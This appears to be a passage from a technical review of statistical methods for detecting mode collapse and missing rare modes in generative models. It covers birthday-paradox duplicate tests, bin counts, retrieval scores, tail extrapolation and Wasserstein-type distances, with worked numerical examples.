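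Testing also takes fewer samples when most of the real data falls into a few categories. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test whose required number of samples depends on the distribution. In favourable cases, this number is roughly proportional to ‖q‖₂⸝₃/e², where ‖q‖₂⸝₃ is the sum of the category probabilities raised to the power 2/3, itself raised to the power 3/2. ‖q‖₂⸝₃ equals 1,000 for a million equally common categories but only 10 for a hundred. At e = 0.01, the test would need on the order of 10 million samples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

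Extra generated samples help less here than they do with a single known region. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (2015) and *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) treat the case where one sample is larger than the other. As the larger sample grows, the problem approaches one in which the evaluator knows one distribution exactly. Even then, if the known distribution is uniform, the evaluator needs on the order of k^(1/2)/e² samples from the other. In the example with k = 1,000,000 and e = 0.01, this is already the larger term, so the reference set would need to be of the same order even with unlimited generated samples.

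In physics and Bayesian statistics, evaluators can often compute the target distribution's density up to a constant and search it for peaks the generator misses, rather than relying only on samples. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) describes a generator that scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard diagnostic computed from its own samples while missing 87% of the target's probability. On test problems with a known answer, Xu's search estimated the missing mass to within 0.001 using 2.7% of the compute needed for training. The method can still miss a peak if each search has too small a chance of reaching it. With language models, evaluators can sometimes use the probabilities the model assigns to text, but a collection of photographs doesn't provide a density to search.

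### Extrapolating a continuous tail

When the rare cases are extreme values of a continuous quantity, such as rainfall or financial losses, moderately extreme examples carry information about more extreme ones. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review the methods that use it. The analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps the m of n observations above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. The probability of exceeding u by more than y is then approximately

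(m/n) · (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape. A positive γ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative γ means the quantity has an upper limit. The formula gives a probability for values larger than any in the sample, which counting samples cannot do.

Estimates of how far the tail extends are very sensitive to γ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reference examples exceed u, and the analyst wants the level that one example in 100,000 exceeds. That level is 6.9σ above the threshold if γ = 0, but 14.9σ if γ = 0.2 and 3.7σ if γ = −0.2. With 100 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.1 when its true value is zero, so the data could hardly rule out any of these three values of γ.

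The method assumes that the tail approaches the generalized Pareto form, as the tails of most textbook distributions do, and that u is high enough for the approximation to hold. The usual calculations also treat observations as independent draws from one distribution. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) makes this assumption for climate simulation output and finds a reasonable fit after adjusting for the season. Engelke and colleagues point out that with several variables, no simple formula covers all the ways extremes can occur together.

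Above all, the method assumes that the tail continues smoothly, and a separate cluster violates that assumption. Suppose B has probability 0.01% and a sample of 10,000 contains only A. An exponential tail fitted to the top 1% of A, along the line towards B, puts the probability of values beyond 8 below one in a billion. The true probability is nearly one in 10,000, because almost all of B lies there. Extrapolation can therefore show that a generator's tail is too thin but cannot reveal a mode with no samples in the reference set.

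Generative models often produce tails that are too thin. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) attributes this largely to training that fits the bulk of the data and gives rare events little influence. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, also points to the Gaussian noise that most GANs take as input, and describes models that use heavy-tailed noise instead. This change can make the tail too heavy. When *E4GEN* (2026) compared two diffusion models of time series, the standard model had a lighter tail than the data and the heavy-tailed model had a heavier one. Even a tail of the right weight would not guarantee realistic extreme events, because it describes how large the values are, not how an event unfolds over time.

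### Rare inputs and rare rules

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when a training set lacks a rare case. Park, Moon and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*, study generators that produce an output for a given input, or covariate, such as a patient's diagnosis. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, averaged over inputs. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If an input value has probability 1/n, a training set of size n misses it about 37% of the time, and the generator has no data from which to learn the right output. This adds a term of order 1/n to the worst-case error.

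Whether that term matters depends on how heavily the score weights large errors. In the simplest setting, with one-dimensional inputs and outputs, the ordinary error is of order n^(−1/3). For n = 32,768 that is 1/32, about a thousand times the size of the rare-input term. If the score averages the fourth power of the distance instead, the ordinary error term is about one millionth, and the rare-input term is 32 times as large. An average of plain distances can therefore be very low even when the output for a rare input is badly wrong. The extra term disappears if the inputs have a density with a fixed positive lower bound, because no region of inputs is then too rare to learn from.

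Park and colleagues also ran simulations with a rare input of this kind. At n = 32,768, most of the fourth-power error of one of their estimators came from training sets that did contain the rare input, but only a few times, which is not enough data to learn its distribution.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies world models, which are programs that predict how an environment responds to actions. A language model writes the program, and the developer accepts it if it reproduces a sample of recorded behaviour. In one experiment, a cart moves along a line until it hits a wall, but the program's specification leaves out the wall. About 1% of random runs reach the wall, so the predicted chance that 40 runs all miss it is 66.2%. A program without the wall passed 66.7% of 300 checks that used 40 runs each. A planner using this program drove the cart into the wall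 and kept it there, scoring 0.02 instead of 17.77.

One run that touches the wall is enough to expose the fault, whereas the counting test with equal sample sizes needs five examples. One run is enough because a developer can give the program and the real system the same input and compare their outputs directly. An image generator's samples are not paired with the images in its reference set in this way.

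A stricter comparison does not help when no run reaches the wall. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from a billionth to 0.3, and the faulty program passed equally often because it is exactly right away from the wall. If no sampled run touches the wall, no score that checks the program only on sampled inputs can distinguish it from a correct one. Testing the program on 40 new, independent runs does help, because the chance that both the original and new runs miss the wall falls to 44%.

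In a further experiment, language models wrote the cart programs. All 20 samples without a wall contact led to an accepted program with no wall. When the sample included a contact, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the correct rule every time. But if the rule depended on a two-dimensional region, such as a disc that stops anything entering it, none of 156 attempts recovered the region, although every sample contained examples of the rule in action. In the version with the widest coverage of the disc's edge, a simple least-squares fit found the region from every sample, but the language model never found it.

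## Tests that count repeats and count samples per region

A collapsed generator repeats itself, so an evaluator can look for collapse by counting repeats among its samples, without a reference set. Surprisingly small batches are enough. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday already exceeds 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turn this birthday paradox into a test for image generators:

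1. Draw a batch of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to flag the 20 or so closest pairs.
3. Look at the flagged pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If batches of size s often contain a duplicate, the generator probably produces only about s² different images.

A generator's support is the set of images it can produce. If it draws evenly from a support of N images, a batch of M contains a duplicate with probability about 1 − exp(−M²/2N). This probability is 50% when N is about 0.72M², so using M² as the estimate at that point slightly overestimates N.

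Arora and Zhang also give a bound for a generator that puts only a share ρ of its output on N images. Their paper gives the chance of a duplicate as at least 1 − exp(−M²ρ/2N), but the exponent should contain ρ² instead of ρ, because both members of a pair must come from those N images. Suppose 10% of the output falls on 1,000 images and the rest never repeats. For a batch of M = 100, the printed formula gives 39%, while the true chance is about 5%. The error makes little difference when ρ is close to 1, as it is in the paper's estimates of support size.

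Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the estimate of support size depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) points out that visual inspection guards against false positives. The automatic measure can still miss duplicates, which makes the support look larger than it is.

### The theorem behind the test and the results for early GANs

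The test grew out of a theorem by Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. The theorem considers a discriminator with p adjustable parameters and a generator that produces only m images, drawn at random from the data distribution. Once m is of the order of p/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, no discriminator of that size can separate the generator from the full distribution by more than ε. Networks with p parameters can differ from one another in only so many ways, so with enough images, the average output of every such network is within ε of its average over the whole distribution. More training images do not help the discriminator, because its size is the constraint.

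The theorem shows that a generator with a small support can nearly satisfy the training objective, but not that training will find one. The support it allows is also not very small. With p = 1 million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images. The theorem alone would therefore not predict the much smaller supports that Arora and Zhang later found.

Other theoretical work limits the theorem's reach. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) shows that GANs can in principle learn a distribution from a manageable number of samples if the discriminators are good at distinguishing the particular generators in use. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives conditions under which the discriminator's distance is zero only for identical distributions. This is compatible with the theorem because a distance can be tiny without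 being zero.

Arora and Zhang tested GANs that are now outdated. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, they found a duplicate at least half the time in batches of about 400 images from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. This suggests a support of under 160,000 images, smaller than the training set. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to the generator's inputs, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests a support of about a million images.

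Stacked GAN was tested on CIFAR-10 one class at a time. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and in batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The implied support sizes range from 2,500 to 250,000 images per class, while the dataset has 6,000 real images of each. The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the model was not simply memorising.

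In a further experiment, which Arora and Zhang call crude, the support of a DCGAN grew almost in proportion to the size of its discriminator before levelling off. The test was inconclusive for variational autoencoders because the faces they generated were too blurry for anyone to judge whether two were the same.

### What a count of repeats misses

The birthday test doesn't use real data, so it can detect a lack of variety but can't identify which part of the data is missing. Suppose the data in the two-cluster example consist of 100,000 equally common images, 99,000 in A and 1,000 in B.

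| Generator | Batch size for a 50% chance of a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Matches the data | 373 |
| Omits B | 371 |
| Omits half of all the images | 264 |
| Repeats 1,000 stored images | 38 |
| Produces one particular image half the time | 3 |

The test exposes memorisation and severe collapse with a few dozen samples. An evaluator would have to distinguish a batch size of 371 from one of 373 to notice the loss of B. In the harder version, where B has 100 images, the batch size does not change.

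The last row shows how strongly one repeated image affects the result. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from a huge number of others. A batch of 20 contains that image at least twice about 61% of the time, which would suggest a support of only 400. They found a similar case in a DCGAN trained on bedroom photographs. The most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The remaining pairs did not look alike.

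The count therefore measures the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples are identical, not the number of possible images. For k equally likely images, it equals 1/k. Ecologists call it the Simpson index and use it to measure species diversity. *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025) lists this and other uses. The usual estimator divides the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs, and *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Renyi Entropy* (2026) analyses it. The inverse of the collision probability is an effective support. In the example of the 10% image, the effective support is about 100 no matter how many other images there are.

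Estimates based on one or two repeats are very uncertain. *Efficient Fidelity Estimation with Few Local Pauli Measurements* (2025), a paper on quantum states, describes a version of the test that keeps sampling until r repeats have appeared and estimates the support size as S²/(2r), where S is the number of samples drawn. For a uniform distribution, the relative error is about 1/√r, or 32% for ten repeats.

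If no samples repeat, the count gives only a lower limit on the support size. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026), which measures how concentrated a language model's continuations are, records the number of samples as the effective support in that case. That number can be far too low. If 1,000 samples from a uniform distribution contain no repeats, the support size is at least about 167,000 with 95% confidence.

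### Counting samples per bin

To find out what is missing, an evaluator has to compare the generator with real data region by region. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, divide the training images into K groups with k-means clustering, which places K centres so that images lie close to their nearest one. Each centre defines a bin, and each generated image goes into the bin with the nearest centre. For every bin, they compare the share of real images, P_r, with the share of generated images, P_g, using

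z = (P_r − P_g) / √(P(1 − P)(1/n_r + 1/n_g)),

where n_r and n_g are the sample sizes and P is the bin's share of the two samples combined. The final score is the proportion of bins that differ at the 5% level. It should be about 0.05 if the distributions are identical.

The table gives some of their results for 20,000 images from each source, compared with the CelebA training set.

| Source of the images | 100 bins | 200 bins | 300 bins |
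|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Held-out photographs | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| WGAN-GP (a GAN) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| DCGAN (a GAN) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| BEGAN (a GAN) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Held-out photographs are the best baseline, and they scored above 0.05 every time. The scores also depend on the number of bins. WGAN-GP appears to improve from 0.42 to 0.27 as the number of bins increases, at least partly because each bin then holds fewer images and the test has less power. The Gaussian mixture may have had an advantage, since it was initialised from a k-means clustering like the one that defined the bins. But Richardson and Weiss report that it still beat most of the GANs when they initialised it differently, and that another clustering method gave consistent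 results.

An evaluator can also inspect the images in each bin. For BEGAN, Richardson and Weiss show bins with too many generated faces and others with too few, and find that the bins reflect features such as sunglasses, hats, colours and pose. Blurring or a shift in colour can move images into a neighbouring bin, so a significant difference in a bin's count does not prove that a mode is missing. Such moves may partly explain why the variational autoencoder scored so badly.

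The space in which samples are clustered matters as much as the number of bins. Richardson and Weiss cluster raw pixels, which avoids missing differences that an embedding network fails to detect but groups images by overall appearance. *GANSynth* (2019), on generating musical notes, applies the same test with 50 bins to spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

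Clustering can also hide a rare mode. When k-means divides the two-cluster data into two bins, the best division separates A from B if B makes up 1% of the data. If B makes up only 0.1%, the best division cuts A in half and leaves B in one of the halves, so dropping B changes that bin's count too little to notice.

Even when B has its own bin, losing it can barely change the overall score. With 20,000 real and 20,000 generated images, and B making up 0.1% of the real ones, that bin would hold about 20 real images and no generated ones, a difference with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. But with 100 bins, about five, give or take two, would be significant by chance alone, and losing B raises the expected count only to about six. Evaluators looking for a dropped mode should therefore examine the individual p-values, corrected for the number of bins.

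### Counting with a classifier

If the modes correspond to known classes, an evaluator can label the generated samples with a trained classifier and count how many classes appear, as on Stacked MNIST, or compare each class's share of the samples with its share of the real data.

Several scores reduce the classifier's output to one number. The best known is the Inception Score, which Borji defines as the exponential of the average KL divergence between the classifier's prediction for each generated image and its average prediction over all of them. When the classifier is certain about every image, the score is an effective number of classes. In the two-cluster example, the real data score 1.06 and the generator that omits B scores 1.00. A generator that produced A and B equally often would score 2.00, although its proportions would be badly wrong.

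The Mode Score is supposed to correct this by including the class shares in the training data, but in Borji's formula those shares cancel out, so the result always equals the Inception Score. The AM Score does use them. It is the average uncertainty of the classifier's predictions plus the KL divergence from the training shares to the generated shares, and lower values are better. The divergence grows without limit as a class disappears, but it is only 0.014 if the generator makes B at a tenth of its proper rate, and a small change in the classifier's certainty could outweigh that.

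Classification errors limit how rare a mode these methods can check. Suppose a classifier labels 0.1% of images from A as B. Among 10,000 samples from the generator that omits B, it would label about ten as B, enough to count the class as present. In the harder version of the example, 10,000 real images would also be expected to contain about ten from B. Running the same classifier on those real images exposes the problem, because it would label about 20 of them as B.

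### Counting the real images that samples retrieve

The Image Retrieval Score uses each training image as its own bin. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) find the training image closest to each generated one in an embedding and count the different training images retrieved. Each sample from an ideal generator would be equally likely to retrieve any of the N training images, so N samples would retrieve about 63% of them.

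With fewer samples, the score works much like a birthday test. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 50,000 samples from an ideal generator would repeat a training image about 960 times. A generator that could reach only 80% of those images would produce about 1,200 repeats. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the number of equally likely training images that best explains the observed count.

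Real photographs also retrieve fewer training images than an ideal sample would, because some training images are the nearest neighbour of far more photographs than others. With two query images per training image, an ideal sample would retrieve 86% of the ImageNet training images, but real photographs retrieved between 41% and 71%, depending on the embedding. The 71% came from an untrained network, so a high percentage does not mean that an embedding captures the content of images well. To correct for the uneven retrieval, Dombrowski and colleagues divide the generator's score by the score of real images.

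Dombrowski and colleagues checked the corrected score by removing classes from a set of real ImageNet photographs. The score closely tracked the share of classes that remained, but slightly overestimated it in the middle of the range. It also revealed a severe lack of variety in a generative model of heart ultrasound videos. In that test, 1,277 real frames retrieved 1,159 of the 7,465 training videos, but 1,159 generated frames retrieved only 692. The researchers estimated the model's diversity at 14% of the real data's.

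According to the paper's abstract, no state-of-the-art model surpasses 77% of the diversity of the training data. The 77% comes from one diffusion model, EDM-2-XL, on ImageNet, and a larger version scored 75%. Each model generated the same number of images for every class, so the shortfall probably arose mostly within classes.

A generator that can produce every training image, but produces half of them 3.4 times as often as the other half, would also score about 77%, so the score does not mean that the model cannot produce 23% of the training images. Scores can also exceed 100%. A model that Dombrowski and colleagues designed for diversity scored 151% on a dataset of faces. It received features of real training images as input, which probably made its samples more evenly spread than independently drawn real photographs.

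Like the birthday test, the total is insensitive to the loss of a rare mode. If B makes up 1% of ImageNet-sized data, omitting it adds about ten repeats to the expected 960, but the total varies by about 30 from one set of samples to the next. An evaluator who knew to check B could easily detect the loss from the same retrievals, because B's 12,800 training images should be retrieved about 500 times in 50,000 samples but would hardly be retrieved at all.

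### Counting patterns by frequency

Sorting the bins by how common they are shows whether a generator mainly drops the rare ones. Yamada and Sugiyama (2026), in *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization*, do this for language models that write graphs, such as molecules, as sequences of tokens. They list every connected pattern of nodes and edges that occurs in at least 10% of the training graphs, then do the same for the generated graphs. The missing mass is the share of patterns on the first list, weighted by frequency, that are absent from the second.

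On five small datasets of molecules and proteins, the total missing mass was below 1.5%, but it was between 13.5% and 22% for the rarest tenth of the patterns and at most 0.8% for the rest. On a collection of 3.75 million molecules, the model missed about 7% of the rarest tenth and reproduced the more common patterns almost perfectly. The gap narrowed only slightly as model size increased from 10.5 million to 451 million parameters. A diffusion model trained on the same molecules missed 86% of the rarest tenth and 47% of the most common.

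The cutoff probably explains part of the gap. A pattern that appears in 9.9% of the generated graphs counts as missing because the cutoff is 10%. With 1,024 generated graphs, the number used for the small datasets, a pattern with a true frequency of 10.5% would fall below the cutoff about 30% of the time, even with a perfect generator. Yamada and Sugiyama also drew random samples from the training graphs, and on the small datasets these had a total missing mass similar to the model's. The "rare" patterns here appear in roughly one graph in ten, so a pattern as uncommon as B, at 1% or 0.1%, would not have been on the first list.

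## Wasserstein distance and its sample requirements

The Wasserstein distance needs no bins and accounts for the distance between samples, whereas counting samples per bin ignores how far apart the bins are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

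A plan for moving the earth is called a coupling. It is a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q. The two most common versions of the distance are

W₁(P, Q) = min E‖X − Y‖ and W₂(P, Q) = (min E‖X − Y‖²)^(1/2),

where each minimum is over all couplings. With n real and n generated examples, the best plan pairs each generated example with exactly one real one, and finding it is known as the assignment problem. Suppose that the generated examples lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the real ones at 1, 2 and 9. There are six possible pairings:

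| Generated → real | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0→1, 1→2, 2→9 | 9 | 51 |
| 0→2, 1→1, 2→9 | 9 | 53 |
| 0→1, 1→9, 2→2 | 9 | 65 |
| 0→2, 1→9, 2→1 | 11 | 69 |
| 0→9, 1→1, 2→2 | 9 | 81 |
| 0→9, 1→2, 2→1 | 11 | 83 |

The lowest total distance is 9, so W₁ = 9/3 = 3. Four pairings achieve it, including one that leaves two points in place and moves the third from 0 to 9. Squaring the distances gives long moves more weight, so only the first pairing is best for W₂, which is √(51/3), or about 4.1.

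On a line, pairing the points in sorted order always gives a best plan, but this shortcut doesn't work in more dimensions. Bischoff and colleagues note that the standard exact algorithm, the Hungarian method, takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so doubling the sample makes the calculation take eight times as long.

### The exact distance for the two-cluster example

For the generator that omits B, one transport plan leaves 99% of the output where it is and moves the other 1% by the vector from A's centre to B's, which turns that part of A into B. The average distance moved is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so W₁ is at most 0.1.

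A second formula for W₁ shows that no plan moves the mass a shorter average distance. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) gives W₁ as the largest possible gap between the average of a function f over P and its average over Q, where f may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The coordinate along the line from A to B is one such function. Its average is 0.1 for the data and 0 for the generator, so W₁ is at least 0.1. The plan shows that W₁ is also at most 0.1, so it is exactly 0.1 in any number of dimensions.

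If B holds 0.1% of the data, the same argument gives 0.01. W₁ equals the lost probability times the distance it has to move, so it is linear in the lost probability. The table compares this fault with others, using 20 dimensions and B holding 1% of the data unless stated otherwise.

| Generator's output | W₁ |
|---|---|
| B omitted | 0.1 |
| B omitted, with B at 0.1% of the data | 0.01 |
| B at a tenth of its proper rate | 0.09 |
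| Every sample shifted by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The centre of A half the time, otherwise like the data | about 2.2 |
| Both clusters, with a tenth of the real spread | about 4.0 |
| 1,000 stored training examples, repeated at random | over 3 |

W₁ is therefore much more sensitive to collapse and memorisation than to the loss of a rare mode. The value alone also can't show what is wrong, since a barely visible shift of every sample gives the same W₁ as the loss of B.

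W₂ behaves differently because it squares the transport distance. Moving 1% of A directly onto B would give W₂² = 0.01 × 100 = 1. Moving the 1% of A that already lies nearest to B, and shifting the rest of A slightly to fill the gap, lowers W₂² to about 0.55 and W₂ to 0.74. With B at 0.1%, W₂² is about 0.045 and W₂ about 0.21. Making the mode ten times rarer thus lowers W₂² by a factor of about 12, but W₂ by a factor of only 3.5.

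### How slowly the floor falls

These are population values. With finite samples, the noise floor falls very slowly in high dimensions as the sample grows. R. M. Dudley showed in the 1960s that the average W₁ between a distribution with a density and a sample of n points from it shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. He also showed that bounded data achieve this rate when d is above 2.

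*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) extends the upper bound to unbounded data whose tails are not too heavy. For W₁, the bound on the error is of order n^(−1/2) in one dimension, n^(−1/2) times a logarithmic factor in two, and n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions.

The rate is slow because n samples leave much of the space empty. If a d-dimensional cube is split into n equal small cubes, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), and n points are drawn uniformly at random from the large cube, about 37% of the small cubes will contain no point. The probability in each empty cube must move to a point outside it, and a fixed proportion of that probability must move a distance of at least order n^(−1/d). Choosing the points carefully doesn't help much, because Weed and Bach's lower bound applies to any distribution on n points, including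 the output of a generator that stores n examples.

Halving an error of order n^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as many samples. That is 8 times as many in 3 dimensions, about 1,000 times as many in 10, and about 1 million times as many in 20.

In the 20-dimensional version of the two-cluster example, with 10,000 examples on each side, a typical example's nearest neighbour in the other set is more than 3 units away. The floor must therefore be above 3, whereas omitting B produces a W₁ of only 0.1. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured W₁ between pairs of samples from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, with up to 10,000 points in each, and extrapolated the trend. They estimate that lowering the floor to 0.1 would take over 10²⁰ samples, and lowering it to 0.01 would take over 10⁴⁰. Omitting B gives these values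 of W₁ when B holds 1% and 0.1% of the data, respectively.

### Intrinsic dimension

The d in these rates can be smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, points on a flat sheet in a 1,000-dimensional space behave like two-dimensional data. Weed and Bach define d by counting the balls of diameter ε needed to cover nearly all of the data. If this count grows like ε^(−d) as ε shrinks, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/d).

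A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but Stanczuk and colleagues cite research that puts the intrinsic dimension of that dataset, and of CelebA, at around 20. Even at that lower dimension, halving the floor takes about a million times as many samples.

The effective dimension can also depend on the scale. Weed and Bach show that if the data lie in m tight clusters, the error is at most a constant times √(m/n), regardless of dimension, until n is large enough that √(m/n) is about the width of a cluster. An embedding that packs each kind of example tightly, with wide gaps between kinds, should therefore make a missing kind easier to detect. The two-cluster example doesn't benefit from this in high dimensions because its clusters are too wide. With 1,000 coordinates, a typical point lies 31.6 from the centre of its cluster, about three times the distance between the centres.

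### Why a collapsed generator can score better than real data

The bias also depends on the generator, and it can favour a collapsed one. Stanczuk and colleagues compared batches of real CelebA faces with batches of other real faces, of copies of the average face, and of the centres of clusters of faces. The other real faces were further from the real batches than either the copies of the average face (mean W₁ of 47.91) or the cluster centres (39.44).

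Two independent points from a d-dimensional Gaussian are typically √(2d) apart, but each is only √d from the mean. In 1,000 dimensions these distances are 44.7 and 31.6. Unless the samples are large enough for most points to have a close neighbour, a generator that produces only the mean will have a lower W₁ than a perfect one. In the Gaussian experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues, this happened above about 15 dimensions.

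The same bias affects training. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a GAN trained with a close approximation of W₁ between batches produced blurry faces resembling cluster centres, while a GAN whose loss approximated W₁ poorly produced realistic faces.

An evaluator who checks only whether W₁ exceeds the real-data floor would pass the generator that repeats the mean, because its W₁ of 31.6 is below the floor of 44.7. An unusually low value should therefore raise suspicion too. A permutation test would catch this generator without modification. After shuffling, each set is about half copies of the mean and half real examples. The optimal transport plan pairs copies with copies at zero distance, so the shuffled distances average only about 22, which makes the observed 31.6 unusually high.

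### What a calibrated test can recover

As the sample grows, random fluctuations in W₁ shrink much faster than the floor. For data in a space of diameter 1, Weed and Bach prove that the distance between a sample of n points and its distribution exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²), regardless of dimension. With 10,000 points, the distance has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 0.012. A sample 100 times as large would cut that margin tenfold, but in 20 dimensions it would lower the floor by only about a fifth. A test calibrated on real data can therefore detect differences far smaller than the floor.

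However, calibration cannot restore the full response to a missing mode. In the two-cluster example with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples on each side, every match already covers a long distance in directions unrelated to B. The 10 units between the centres combine with that distance by Pythagoras's theorem instead of adding to it. Each real B example with no generated counterpart therefore adds about 1.1 to the total matched distance (45.8 instead of 44.7). Omitting B raises the measured W₁ by about 0.01, although the population value is 0.1.

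If the evaluator calibrates on fresh pairs of real samples, W₁ varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.007. When the cluster is missing, W₁ then exceeds the 95% threshold a little under half the time. If B's share is only 0.1%, the test rejects barely more often than its false alarm rate. A permutation test reduces some of this variation by keeping the pooled examples fixed, but it can't make up for a reference set with too few examples of B.

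In low dimensions, the floor comes mainly from chance differences in group shares. Fournier and Guillin point out that when data fall into separated groups, these differences alone cause an error of order n^(−1/2). Two real samples of 10,000 typically differ by about 0.14 percentage points in B's share, and moving that difference a distance of 10 adds 0.014 to the Wasserstein distance. This is well below the 0.1 caused by omitting B. In the harder version, chance adds about 0.0045 and omitting B adds 0.01, so the margin is much narrower.

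### Sinkhorn divergence

One remedy is to change the distance so that it needs fewer samples. The Sinkhorn divergence adds a penalty to the transport cost:

W_ε(P, Q) = min { E‖X − Y‖ + ε · KL(coupling ‖ independent pairing) }.

The penalty favours plans that spread each point's probability over many destinations, so the result depends less on the exact position of each point. Even two identical distributions then have a positive cost, which the divergence removes by subtraction:

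S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½W_ε(P, P) − ½W_ε(Q, Q).

S_ε approaches W₁ as ε approaches zero, and a kernel distance as ε grows. The kernel distance's error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their 20-dimensional Gaussian experiment with ε = 100 and found values close to 0 with only 500 samples.

Raising ε lowers the floor but also weakens the signal. In the limit of large ε, the divergence for the generator that omits B is the square of the lost share times a constant, about 5.5 in 20 dimensions. It equals 0.00055 when B is 1% of the data and 0.0000055 when B is 0.1%. The signal therefore falls a hundredfold when the mode is ten times rarer, whereas W₁ falls only tenfold. A small ε keeps the divergence closer to linear in the lost share, but the floor is then high again.

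*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Sinkhorn divergence to image embeddings. The results were better when the subtracted terms were estimated from separate halves of each sample, which doubles the number of samples required. Even ignoring this doubling, the divergence needed fewer samples than FID, but still the same order of magnitude.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces the problem to one dimension, where it is easy. It projects both samples onto a random line, sorts the projected values, computes the one-dimensional distance, and averages the results over many lines. Berthet and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the number of samples needed to estimate it does not depend on the dimension of the data.

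The signal does shrink as the dimension grows. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly at right angles to the line between the centres of clusters A and B, so the projected gap between the centres is typically about 10/√d, while the spread within each cluster stays at 1. In the 2,048 dimensions of the Inception embedding, the gap of 10 shrinks to about 0.2, and the projected clusters overlap almost completely. Only about one random line in 170,000 would keep the centres at least 1 unit apart.

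When averaged over lines, W₁ still grows linearly with the lost share, but omitting B gives a value of only about 0.0018, down from 0.1. The distance between two real samples of 5,000 would be about 0.026.

The version based on W₂² also loses the linear response. When the projected clusters overlap, removing B looks like a small shift of the mean, equal to the lost share times the projected gap. W₂² squares this shift, so the signal scales with the square of the lost share. A mode ten times rarer therefore gives a signal a hundred times weaker, compared with about 12 times weaker for W₂² without slicing.

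Bischoff and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared 10,000 samples from a standard Gaussian with 10,000 from a copy shifted by 1 in one coordinate. As they increased the number of coordinates from 5 to 1,000, the sliced distance could no longer reliably distinguish the two. It did much better when every coordinate differed. Bischoff and colleagues point to methods that choose informative directions instead of random ones. The evaluator then needs to check those directions on fresh samples, as with regions chosen after seeing the data.

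They also tested whether the sliced distance detects missing modes by comparing the ImageNet test set with images from a class-conditional diffusion model, varying how many of the 1,000 classes they included. The control used generated images drawn at random from all classes. With few classes, the sliced distance was clearly larger than in the control, but with 800 or more it was comparable. A generator could therefore omit up to a fifth of the classes without clearly increasing the distance in this comparison. The other distances tested, including FID, had the same limitation.

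### The Monge Inception Distance

The metric that Berthet and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose in *MIND* is the Monge Inception Distance. It is a sliced W₂² on Inception features:

MIND = 3d × the average of W₂² over M random directions.

The factor 3d, about 6,000 for these features, is meant to make scores similar in size to FID scores and has no statistical purpose. The paper recommends 5,000 samples and finds that 100 to 1,000 directions are enough.

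Most of their experiments use 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images and ask how often sampling noise leads a metric to the wrong conclusion:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell a diffusion model's images from real ones | MIND needed about 5,000 samples, FID more than 10,000 |
| Rank five stages of one model's training, with 10 to 10,000 samples | MIND performed about as well as a kernel distance and a sliced version of FID |
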